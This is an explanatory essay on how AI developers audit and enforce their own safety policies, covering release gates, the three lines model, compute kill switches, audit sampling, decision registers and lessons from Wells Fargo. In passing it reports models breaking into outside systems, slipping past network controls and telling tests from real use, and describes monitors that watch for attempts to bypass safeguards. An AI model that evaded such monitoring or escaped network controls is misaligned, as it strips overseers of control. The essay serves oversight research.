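# Internal audit and enforcement of safety policies at AI developers

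## Who checks whom inside an AI developer

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety policy, known generally as a "frontier safety framework", which sets out the company's own rules on severe risks from its models, such as help with making a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. They also noted that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

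A voluntary rule binds a team of engineers only if the company enforces it. So someone inside the company has to check what the team is doing, and someone has to be able to stop it.

### One model from training to release

Most safety policies are conditional promises that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before it takes step Z. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the policies of twelve companies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies usually include capability thresholds (descriptions of the abilities a model would need to pose a severe risk), security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), safeguards against misuse, and conditions for calling off a release. METR's 2025 edition also lists conditions for halting development,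 and an intention to test models at full strength so that the results don't understate the models' abilities.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), one way for a model to count as "High" in cybersecurity is to automate a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target. One way to count as "Critical" is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

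During training, OpenAI must meet a set security standard for any model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. By November 2026, OpenAI was also training its frontier models in sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments with no live internet access. It required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, as the company explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

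Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, comes next, often before any public release. Staff use the model for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same OpenAI post, lists the wider internet, the messaging system Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure as things the model can access. Under the 2025 framework, a model with a High rating for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment (the model acting on aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use.

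Outsiders see less of internal deployment than of any other stage. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers increasingly use very capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. When a public product misbehaves, people notice and the company often responds, but internal use produces no such signal, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. In April 2025, the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* described the governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. That description is too strong for late 2026, at least for OpenAI, which says it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

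The same model needs safeguards against misuse before public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for meeting Californian and European rules, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level, and to record why it judged the risk acceptable. This kind of checkpoint is a release gate, where a model or a change may not go ahead until a named person or body approves it.

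After reviewers approve a model, the company trains it further or connects it to new products, and after a few months the version in use differs somewhat from the one they approved. OpenAI says it may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has materially changed. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether to update its safety report. Someone still has to notice when a change is large enough to materially affect the risk, and that person is probably on the team that wants to release it.

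### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide risk management among three "lines". Operating teams manage the risks of their own work, specialists support and challenge them, and internal audit checks both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes which teams would make up each line in an AI company.

The first line is the deployment team, the people who build, change or release a model. Responsibility starts with the research lead or product manager in charge and runs up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second line consists of specialists in risk, law and compliance, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole process. They draft company-wide procedures, advise teams on following them, and object when a team manages its risks badly. The second line would normally include a central safety function, meaning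 the staff, officer or committee that sets safety requirements for the whole company and checks that teams meet them.

Internal audit is the third line. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes it as a corporate unit that evaluates risk management, is separate from senior management and reports directly to the board of directors. The paper distinguishes this from the looser everyday sense of "internal audit", which can mean any check a company runs on itself. The unit provides assurance, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) defines as evidence-backed statements that a company's governance, risk management and controls are effective.

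A safety team can't independently check safeguards it built itself. Suppose it writes the requirement that a model must not help with cyberattacks, builds the classifier (a smaller model that screens requests) to enforce it, and designs the test that the classifier has to pass. If the team overlooked some way of disguising a request, the classifier won't catch it and the test won't include it. The board then learns from a clean result only that the safeguard met its makers' expectations. It is also awkward for the team to report its own failure when colleagues are waiting to launch. These problems can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. The team's opinion is still valuable evidence, because the team may well know more about the safeguard than anyone else at the company.

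Which line a team belongs to depends on its responsibilities rather than its title. Schuett notes that a legal team belongs to the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance, and to the second line only if it advises without deciding. By the same reasoning, a safety team that builds safeguards is doing first-line work.

In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% said their organisation followed the model, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that the specialists are too close to the people pursuing profits, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Extra lines can also lead everyone to assume that someone else is responsible.

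Most AI developers had not adopted even the outline by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the published policies, reports that only the Emirati company G42 mentions independent internal audits. G42 scored 25% on that criterion because its audits would verify compliance with the policy but might not test whether the controls worked. It scored zero on having an established central risk function.

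### Evaluating, monitoring, auditing, investigating

People use these words loosely, and a company can be good at one of the activities while neglecting another.

An evaluation, usually run before a gate, tests what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The results are always partial. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment.

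Monitoring checks what a model is doing as it runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that inspects the model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) it produces. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which search the model's actions for problems such as data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards. The checking adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses.

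An audit of a process examines the people and procedures around a model rather than the model itself. It checks whether the team ran the tests that the policy calls for, whether the right person approved the result, and whether anyone could have overridden the release gate. Gomez and colleagues list release gates, escalation and override controls among the things for internal auditors to examine. Outside auditors can do similar work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines its subject as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with ongoing evaluation of the developer's systems and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. The line between auditing and evaluation is blurry. Schuett counts METR as an auditor for the purposes of his 2023 article, but notes that METR doesn't see itself as one.

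Some failures to follow a safety policy can be found only by checking the developer's process, and Anthropic provides a small example. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. It found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, judged the risk minimal in each case, which seems fair for a three-day delay. But testing a model could not have revealed the missed deadline, which had to be found by comparing the evaluation dates with the policy. Anthropic was also reviewing its own compliance, and one of its remedies was to lengthen the three-month interval to six months.

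A breach investigation starts from a particular event. Investigators want to know what happened, why, and how far the damage went; OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the terms root cause, scope and impact. The first sign of a breach may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. An auditor might have found the same weakness months earlier, before anything had gone wrong.

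All four produce findings, which change nothing until they reach someone who can act on them. Escalation means passing a concern or a disputed decision to someone with more authority, up to the board if necessary. Good escalation rules also cover what happens while a dispute is unresolved. Help Net Security reports that at OpenAI, likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

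### The enforcement levers

An enforcement lever is anything the company can use to make a team comply. The levers below run from mildest to strongest. Companies assign them differently, so the middle column gives the likely holder in a conventionally structured company.

| Lever | Who would normally hold it | What using it costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Required fix | The central safety function, or the team's own manager | Engineering time and usually a short delay |
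| Loss of access to a model, its weights or a tool | The security team | Slower work for the people affected, and time spent handling exceptions |
| Withheld compute | Whoever runs the computing clusters | Experiments that don't run, and research plans that slip |
| Blocked release | Senior executives on the advice of a safety committee, with the board above them | Lost revenue and lost ground to competitors |
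| Stopped training run | The head of research or the chief executive | Idle hardware, and delay to every product that depends on the run |
| Discipline or dismissal | Managers with the personnel and legal departments; the board, for the chief executive | Loss of scarce staff, possible lawsuits, and colleagues who grow warier of admitting mistakes |

Internal audit reports to the board and has no enforcement powers. Others order the fixes, because auditors who did so would soon be auditing their own instructions.

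Some enforcement is mild. OpenAI commits to a remediation plan if it finds that it has not adhered to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it maintains under the European Union's code of practice for AI models, but the framework names no penalty for the people responsible. A developer can also enforce its policies by limiting access, without separate disciplinary action. Under security plans that Anthropic described in October 2024, staff would get only temporary access to model weights, and only with a stated justification and another employee's approval. Anthropic could then cut off an employee who broke the rules by refusing their next request.

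OpenAI built something close to a compute lever in November 2026. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes a central service, Control Room, that sits between research jobs and the models they call on. Every job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough. The job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. Once someone cancels the number, the job stops receiving output from the model within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request fails too. This makes the control hard to evade, but a fault in one service can halt research.

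Stronger enforcement measures are far more disruptive. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. The month before, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security, the stricter security standards that followed caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major model appeared about every 110 days, so two weeks is roughly an eighth of that interval. OpenAI has also held back the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra.

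Dismissal is the harshest penalty a company can impose on a person, but it may leave the dangerous model in place, and management can also use it against an employee who raises a concern. Its most consequential use is against the chief executive. Schuett observes that a board can replace one who repeatedly puts profits before safety.

### The enforcers work for the company

The central difficulty of internal enforcement is that nearly everyone in the middle column of that table works for the company whose plans the lever would interrupt. A safety officer who blocks a release delays the revenue that pays for the safety team, annoys the executives who decide on promotions, and perhaps lowers the value of the officer's own shares.

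Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. A board can overrule executives, but Schuett points out that its outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what those executives tell them. Internal audit exists partly to give directors another source of information, though he warns that senior management can capture the auditors too.

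The company also writes the rules and decides how its teams are organised. Anthropic lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026. Some revisions clarified the policy and others added outside review, so a revision does not prove evasion. Still, a team that cannot meet a rule can hope the company will change it. The teams that check compliance can change too. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks from its models in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

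Employees do sometimes halt work. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, which must have been expensive. But that halt came after a model had slipped past the company's network controls, and the August pause came after the Hugging Face break-in. Stopping a lucrative project on a colleague's warning, before anything has visibly gone wrong, is much harder. OpenAI may have done so with GPT-6.1 Astra, though the public account of that decision comes from the company itself.

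## Two proposals: an internal audit function and a register of decisions

If the people who check a deployment team answer to the same executives as the team does, the board needs information from someone who doesn't. Schuett proposes an internal audit function to provide it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers keep a register of consequential decisions, recording who made each one and who objected, and publish a summary. The proposals complement each other, since auditors need records to examine and a company can easily leave gaps in a register that nobody checks.

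### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett starts from five problems. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, sometimes long after release. Developers can't reliably prevent a released model from doing harm, partly because users find ways around its safeguards. Models spread quickly through copying, theft or the open publication of their weights. The risks are hard to assess, since many have no precedent and the methods for assessing them are new. And as of 2024, the leading developers did not seem to follow ordinary good practice in risk management. Relying only on public information, Schuett saw no sign that they had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function.

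Auditors can't do much directly about the first three problems, since they don't make a model easier to control or a stolen copy easier to recover. The case for auditors rests on the other two problems, because they can discover that a company's risk assessment is wrong or that the company has written rules that nobody follows.

Schuett suggests how auditors could address four weaknesses in developers' tests for dangerous abilities. A developer may never test for some ability, so auditors could question how it chose its tests. A laboratory test may be a poor guide to real use, so auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones. The testers may have built the model themselves, so auditors could sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results. A sufficiently capable model might deceive the testers, so auditors with enough technical skill could test it for deception themselves.

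Checking compliance with the safety policy is more ordinary work. Auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a team had taken the policy seriously or had only completed the formalities to avoid an expensive pause.

The board would also understand its company better. A chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that account. Schuett cites OpenAI's board as a cautionary example. It dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld important information. Schuett doesn't claim that an audit function would have changed the outcome, which seems right, since the reported dispute was over whether directors could trust Altman, and auditors mostly test controls.

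The last benefit Schuett describes is that staff could report concerns to internal audit. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who can take the matter to the board. Because the auditors work inside the company, the engineer wouldn't have to reveal dangerous technical details to an outsider. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal audit.

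He also sees three limits. One is that audits create friction, because auditors take up senior researchers' time and their findings can delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in it, which could have added weeks or months. He adds that delay can also be in the company's interest, and gives the example of Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. I don't think that example is strong evidence here. Investors reacted to a mistake they could see, but most breaches of a safety policy never become visible, so the market won't reward a company for catching them.

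Another limit is capture by senior managers, who can influence the auditors informally. Schuett therefore wants outside auditors as well. The function's value also depends on its auditors' ability, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett would train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. These two limits probably make each other worse, because the people best able to judge a safety evaluation will often have worked on one or hope to.

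Schuett concludes that the benefits of internal audit outweigh its limits and calls it an "obvious first step". However, he had no audit function at an AI developer to study, and the research he cites on the value of internal audit comes from other industries. He also does not specify what the auditors would do from day to day.

### The audit cycle

Gomez and colleagues take up that practical question. Their design begins with the company's largest risks, rather than visiting every department in turn.

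The auditors first study the company's strategy, structure and public commitments. They then list its risks and rate each one for likelihood and impact. In the paper's invented example, the theft of model weights by a foreign state scores 15, and staff misuse of an unreleased model scores 8. Next, the auditors trace how each risk could turn into harm and mark every control along the way. For a catastrophic cyberattack carried out with the company's model, those controls would include:

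- the evaluation that should reveal the model's hacking ability
- the classifier that should block harmful output
- the monitoring that should detect misuse after release
- the incident team that should contain an attack
- the release decision, which should have taken the danger into account

Each control is a candidate for an audit. The head of internal audit turns the candidates into a plan, usually covering the next 12 months, and the board approves it. The paper's sample plan allows 100 days for auditing the cyber evaluations, 100 for the classifier and 80 for incident response. These three audits total 280 days, which is more than one person's working year.

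During fieldwork, the auditors ask whether a control would work if everyone followed it, and then whether people do follow it. Their report goes to management and the board, and gives each finding a severity rating, a recommended fix, management's response and a named owner. In one sample finding, the company deletes the conversations around an incident before investigators can read them. The recommended fix is to keep flagged sessions longer, perhaps 90 days. The auditors later ask for evidence that the owner has made the change.

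### What to audit

Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels.

| Level | A typical question | Cost | How quickly the findings go stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests show what the model can really do? | High, because it takes scarce specialists, secure access and repeated testing | Quickly, as people find new ways around safeguards and developers change their models |
| Systems around the model | Do access controls, logging and incident response work in live use? | Medium, because ordinary IT auditors have most of the skills | At a moderate pace |
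| Governance | Did the right person approve the release, with the right information? | Low, because it relies mainly on interviews and documents | Slowly |

These ratings are the paper's own judgements and no cost figures support them, but the order is plausible. Model-level audits also delay releases the most, although many developers already bring in outside evaluators before a launch and so have some of the necessary arrangements.

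An audit at any one level misses something important. A model-level audit does not protect against theft of the weights. Auditors who examine the surrounding systems can tell whether the company would notice someone bypassing a safeguard, but not how often people succeed. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, so they are an attractive place to start, but they can be falsely reassuring. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet it left known software flaws unpatched and attackers exploited them. Auditing all three levels costs the most, but a weakness that auditors miss at one level may show up at another.

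### Who audits, how often, and with what access

A developer could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the company, can follow a repair over several months, and keep sensitive material inside its security perimeter. Outsiders may still doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. Auditors recruited from its safety team may also end up reviewing controls they helped design, unless the company makes them wait before auditing their old work.

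An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the developer has to share sensitive data with it. The firm will also know less about the technology, and it may want to sell the developer consulting services. The British bank Monzo began with fully outsourced auditors in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues favour the combination, which they call co-sourcing. An employee heads the function and brings in specialists for particular audits, while the most sensitive material stays with staff. Their example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR worked mainly from Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets but made METR dependent on answers from the company it was reviewing.

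Timing audits of AI developers is difficult because auditing standards developed in industries that change more slowly. Companies typically audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. An audit plan written in the summer of 2025 would have been out of date by winter. In August, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people used its model but still directed the operation. By November, it was describing a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation.

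Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different controls at different intervals, because auditing everything each quarter would wear out the teams under review. Yearly audits suit governance and stable systems. Auditors might return every three or six months after a serious incident or where the risk is highest. They would respond to unexpected problems with a rapid review of six to eight weeks, though even that could take up half the time between major models. Software could continuously check logs and access controls, but this is the least mature option, and someone would have to audit the software.

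The auditors' conclusions also depend on what the company lets them see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four types of information:

- **Structural information**, such as organisation charts, policies and board minutes, tells auditors what the company intends. It is fairly safe to share.
- **Procedural information** covers internal procedures, system documentation and evaluation methods. Auditors can use it to judge whether a control could work, but an attacker could use it to plan a way around the control.
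- **Operational information** comes from interviews, walkthroughs and incident records. It is how auditors learn what people do under pressure, including which rules they ignore.
- **Technical information** includes weights, logs, code and test results. It is the most dangerous to share, but nobody can audit a model properly without it.

A company can give auditors partial access. METR had no access to the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model when it reviewed the method OpenAI had used to test whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received temporary, limited access to the internal reasoning of two other OpenAI models. If the company withholds evidence that the auditors need, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the gap affects their conclusions.

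### Working an example: did every change have its sign-off?

Gomez and colleagues don't give sample sizes, but an auditor can calculate them with standard statistics. Suppose a developer's register lists 2,000 approved model changes from the past year, and the safety policy requires a sign-off for each. Reading all 2,000 files to check whether the teams complied would take too long, so the auditor examines a random sample.

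She first has to define a breach. A reasonable definition is that no authorised person approved the change before it went live, or that the approval was for a different version. She also chooses a tolerable breach rate, say 5%, and a confidence level, say 95%.

If a fraction *p* of the changes are breaches, the chance that one randomly chosen change is clean is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* changes in the sample are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants that to be unlikely if the breach rate is as high as the tolerable limit, so she needs:

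(1 − tolerable breach rate)ⁿ ≤ 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *n* gives the smallest sufficient sample, which she rounds up to a whole number:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable breach rate)

Here that is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), or about 58.4, so she needs 59 changes. If all 59 are clean, she can report with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the changes in the register lacked sign-off, because if the true rate were 5% or more, she would see a clean sample less than one time in twenty. As many as 99 of the 2,000 changes might still be breaches. To lower the limit to 1%, she would need 299 clean cases.

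The size of the register hardly affects the number of cases needed. The same 59 cases would be enough for 200,000 changes, and for a very short register the formula gives a slightly higher number than necessary.

Now suppose one of the 59 had no sign-off. That is only 1.7% of the sample, which looks comfortably below 5%. But the auditor has to ask how high the true rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of finding at most one breach. She solves:

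(1 − p)⁵⁹ + 59p(1 − p)⁵⁸ = 0.05

The answer is about 7.8%, so she can no longer claim that the rate is below 5%. If she had wanted to allow for one breach, she should have planned a sample of 93 from the start. Examining 34 more cases after finding the first breach isn't equivalent, because with that approach she would wrongly pass a company with a 5% breach rate about 7.5% of the time. She should also find out why the sign-off was missing, since a forgotten form is much less worrying than an executive who overrode the gate.

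A bigger problem than sample size is that the auditor can't sample a change that nobody entered in the register. If another 150 changes went live without an entry, at least 7% of all changes would have no recorded sign-off, but she could still find no faults in her 59 cases. The missing changes are also the ones most likely to have skipped review.

So before sampling, she has to check the register against what is running. She needs a list of every model version, safeguard setting and AI agent in use. The list should come from the computers that run them, because the deployment team could leave the same change out of both the register and a list it wrote itself. She also needs the deployment logs for the whole year, or she will miss a change that ran for two weeks in March before someone reversed it. At OpenAI, the Control Room service could supply part of this list. Unregistered agents seem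 to be common elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, though they warn that the survey was done for a company that sells control tools and is only a rough guide.

Random sampling also gives a flagship launch the same chance of selection as a minor update. If four of the 2,000 changes are major releases, a sample of 59 will miss all four about 89% of the time. The auditor should take the major releases out of the pool and examine each one in full. She would read the test results and the objections, ask the approver for reasons, and check what changed after approval, because a signature alone is weak evidence that the approver had good grounds for signing.

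### What a decision register would add

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a project, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI systems help build new ones faster than anyone can check them?

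They require each answer to name a person, give a date and include a number that someone else can measure. Each answer must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that there hasn't been one. They would accept "We have not yet stopped anything" but not a description of a committee.

Under the register proposal, a developer would write an entry before acting on each consequential decision. The entry would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Staff would add the outcome later. The register would also cover earlier choices that shape a release, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. It would name anyone who overrode a warning. The public would see a summary without the objectors' names, so that junior staff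 could object safely.

AI agents need their own entries in the register, because an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it.

The developer would also publish a governance map listing who holds each power to stop work, who can override them, and who must be told about the override. For each new generation of model, it would publish how long it takes from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents that team fixed in advance.

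Building and checking times can show when reviews are falling behind, though they don't measure safety, since a long review can still be a bad one. If building time falls from six months to three while checking time rises from two to four, a company could have its next model ready before reviewers have finished with the last. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished work "review debt", and they want each developer to announce in advance which checks it will complete before taking the next step.

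All of this would make an auditor's job easier. In the example above, the auditor could only check whether a signature existed. With a decision register, she could also check whether anyone objected before the decision and whether the approver answered. She could use the governance map to check whether the person who signed had the authority to sign. She could compare two lists to find any agent still running after its expiry date, which would be a breach. She could also recalculate the two numbers from the original logs, which matters because the developer would be doing its own timing at first and could start the building clock late.

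Rosenbacke and colleagues pay particular attention to how many decisions changed after someone objected, which they think reveals more about control than the number of stops does. I find that persuasive, because frequent stops could mean either vigilant supervision or poor work earlier on.

But internal audit would not satisfy them, because an internal auditor is still an employee and so can't be the answer to their second question. They want a team of outside supervisors inside each developer, paid from a shared fund and able to halt specific actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. They think auditors usually arrive after the training run. For now, they ask only for publication, which a developer could do alone, whereas outside supervisors would need a contract with the developer and eventually a law. A developer could also set up internal audit alone, and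 the auditors could check what it publishes.

The evidence for the register is thin. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to stock-exchange circuit breakers, but presents them as illustrations and does not claim they prove the idea would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

The proposal also has drawbacks. Personal responsibility can push people towards whichever decision is easiest to defend, as surgeons can lower their death rates by turning away the sickest patients. A governance map shows outsiders whom to put pressure on. The paper accepts both points, and also that the first company to publish would face some extra administrative work and some harm to its reputation. It may underestimate the legal risk. A list of overridden warnings, with names, would be very useful to anyone suing the company,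 and its lawyers would probably warn it of this.

### What companies promise today

The research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A score of 0% means the policy doesn't mention a practice, and 100% means it covers the practice to the highest standard. The table gives the results for eight of the companies.

| Company | Internal audit | Outside audit | Risk governance overall |
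|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 7% |

Amazon, Nvidia, Magic and Naver also scored zero on internal audit, bringing the total to seven of the twelve companies. G42 promises independent internal audits, and Microsoft does so indirectly, because its policy comes under the company's general governance procedures, which include them. Microsoft got the highest score on internal audit, but only 50%, because the raters couldn't tell whether its auditors would assess AI risks and controls or only check that procedures were followed.

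Commitments to outside audits are stronger. G42 commits to one every year. Anthropic commits to roughly one a year, but the audit covers only whether the company followed its procedures. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

In SaferAI's ratings, a company that copied the best practice on every point would score 75% for risk governance, while the median score is 20%. This gap is the widest in the four areas rated. SaferAI suggests that developers have not adopted governance methods that already exist, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented. That supports Schuett's view that internal audit is an obvious place to start.

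A company with a zero may still have internal auditors. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are publicly listed, and Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies. These three presumably have audit departments, but their safety policies give those departments no stated role in checking AI risk.

The ratings also have some weaknesses. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy, which came second for risk governance. It rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Most importantly, SaferAI graded written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), AI companies have kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

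## What banking and aviation show about internal checks

Internal audit is well established in banking, and aviation has long relied on employees to check their own employer's work. The record of these two industries is the best available evidence on how such checks might work at an AI developer. Wells Fargo had a large audit department while its staff were opening false accounts, and Boeing had engineers with legal authority to refuse approval while it was developing the 737 MAX.

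### Does internal audit reduce misconduct?

Most research on this question compares companies. In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2013; published in *The Accounting Review* in 2015), Ege found that companies with better internal audit were less likely to have managers who misbehaved, even after he controlled for the quality of the board and the external auditor. He counted financial reporting fraud, bribery and misleading disclosure as misconduct, and judged audit quality by criteria from accounting and auditing standard-setters.

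Other researchers have studied earnings management, in which managers adjust the accounts or the business to hit a profit target. Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, found less of it at companies with better internal audit. Ismael and Kamel found that internal auditors' competence mattered more than their independence in the United Kingdom. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, published in 2016, concluded that auditors need both.

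The results are mixed. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* initially linked better internal audit in Malaysia with more abnormal accruals. These are accounting entries that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain, and they are a common sign of earnings management.

These correlations don't establish cause and effect, because companies choose their auditors. An honest chief executive may both hire strong auditors and behave well, while a dishonest one may keep the audit team small and weak. A company with messy accounts may also hire better auditors in response, which could produce a result like the Malaysian one.

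Another problem is that researchers can only count misconduct that someone has discovered. Suppose 10 in every 100 companies falsify their accounts, however good their auditors are. If strong auditors expose 8 of those 10 cases and weak auditors expose 4, strong auditing will appear to double the rate of misconduct.

In *The influence of management's internal audit experience on earnings management*, Ege, Seidel and colleagues (2022) found that managers' past work in internal audit helped to limit earnings management. The result held when they compared each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies can't explain it. But it could still reflect new chief executives who brought in former auditors and cleaned up the accounts in the same year.

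The research moderately supports internal audit, but a board can't use it to estimate how much misconduct a better audit team would prevent. Most of the research is about financial reporting, where auditors have detailed standards to check against. Standards for testing whether an AI model is dangerous are much less settled.

Aobdia's *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality* uses confidential data from the American regulator of audit firms to study how those firms inspect their own work. Partners could often predict when an inspection would come and which of their audits the inspectors would choose, and their teams concentrated their effort on that audit. This finding probably carries over to AI developers. A developer that always audits its flagship launches should expect careful paperwork for those launches and perhaps less careful paperwork for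 everything else.

### What Wells Fargo's auditors knew

For years, Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, estimates that there were millions of these accounts, though lawyers for former executives have criticised the method behind the estimate. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* gives a firmer number, reporting that the bank fired 5,300 people for sales misconduct over five years.

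Wells Fargo had all three lines of the three lines model. Its audit department employed about 1,100 people, and the chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee, much as Schuett recommends for AI developers. Paul McLinko, who reported to Julian, ran the audits of the retail bank.

The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) sets out what the two men knew and what they told the board. Both men contested the decision's findings.

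| Date | What the auditors knew or did | What the board heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to April 2014 | The bank's head of investigations called sales misconduct his top concern, and the *Los Angeles Times* published two articles about it. | Julian presented an assessment that rated the retail bank's risk management satisfactory. |
| 2014 to May 2015 | The auditors checked telephone and online sales, but not how branches opened accounts. | Julian told the risk committee that audits had found nothing systemic. |
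| October 2015 to February 2016 | McLinko removed sales practices from the one planned audit of account opening in branches. The auditors privately concluded that the bank's management of the risk needed improvement. | Two reports to the audit committee still promised that the audit would cover sales practices. Nobody passed on the private conclusion. |
| May 2017 | The auditors rated the bank's management of the risk as weak. | Julian reported the rating, after the bank had already abolished the sales goals. |

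The auditors had information about the problem. Julian sat on a management committee that, from 2014 to 2016, almost always ranked sales conduct among the bank's five highest risks. In November 2013, McLinko received a notice that investigators suspected 177 bankers of moving money to make new accounts look active, and that the bank had dismissed 30 of them. He later admitted that he hadn't read all of it and hadn't told Julian.

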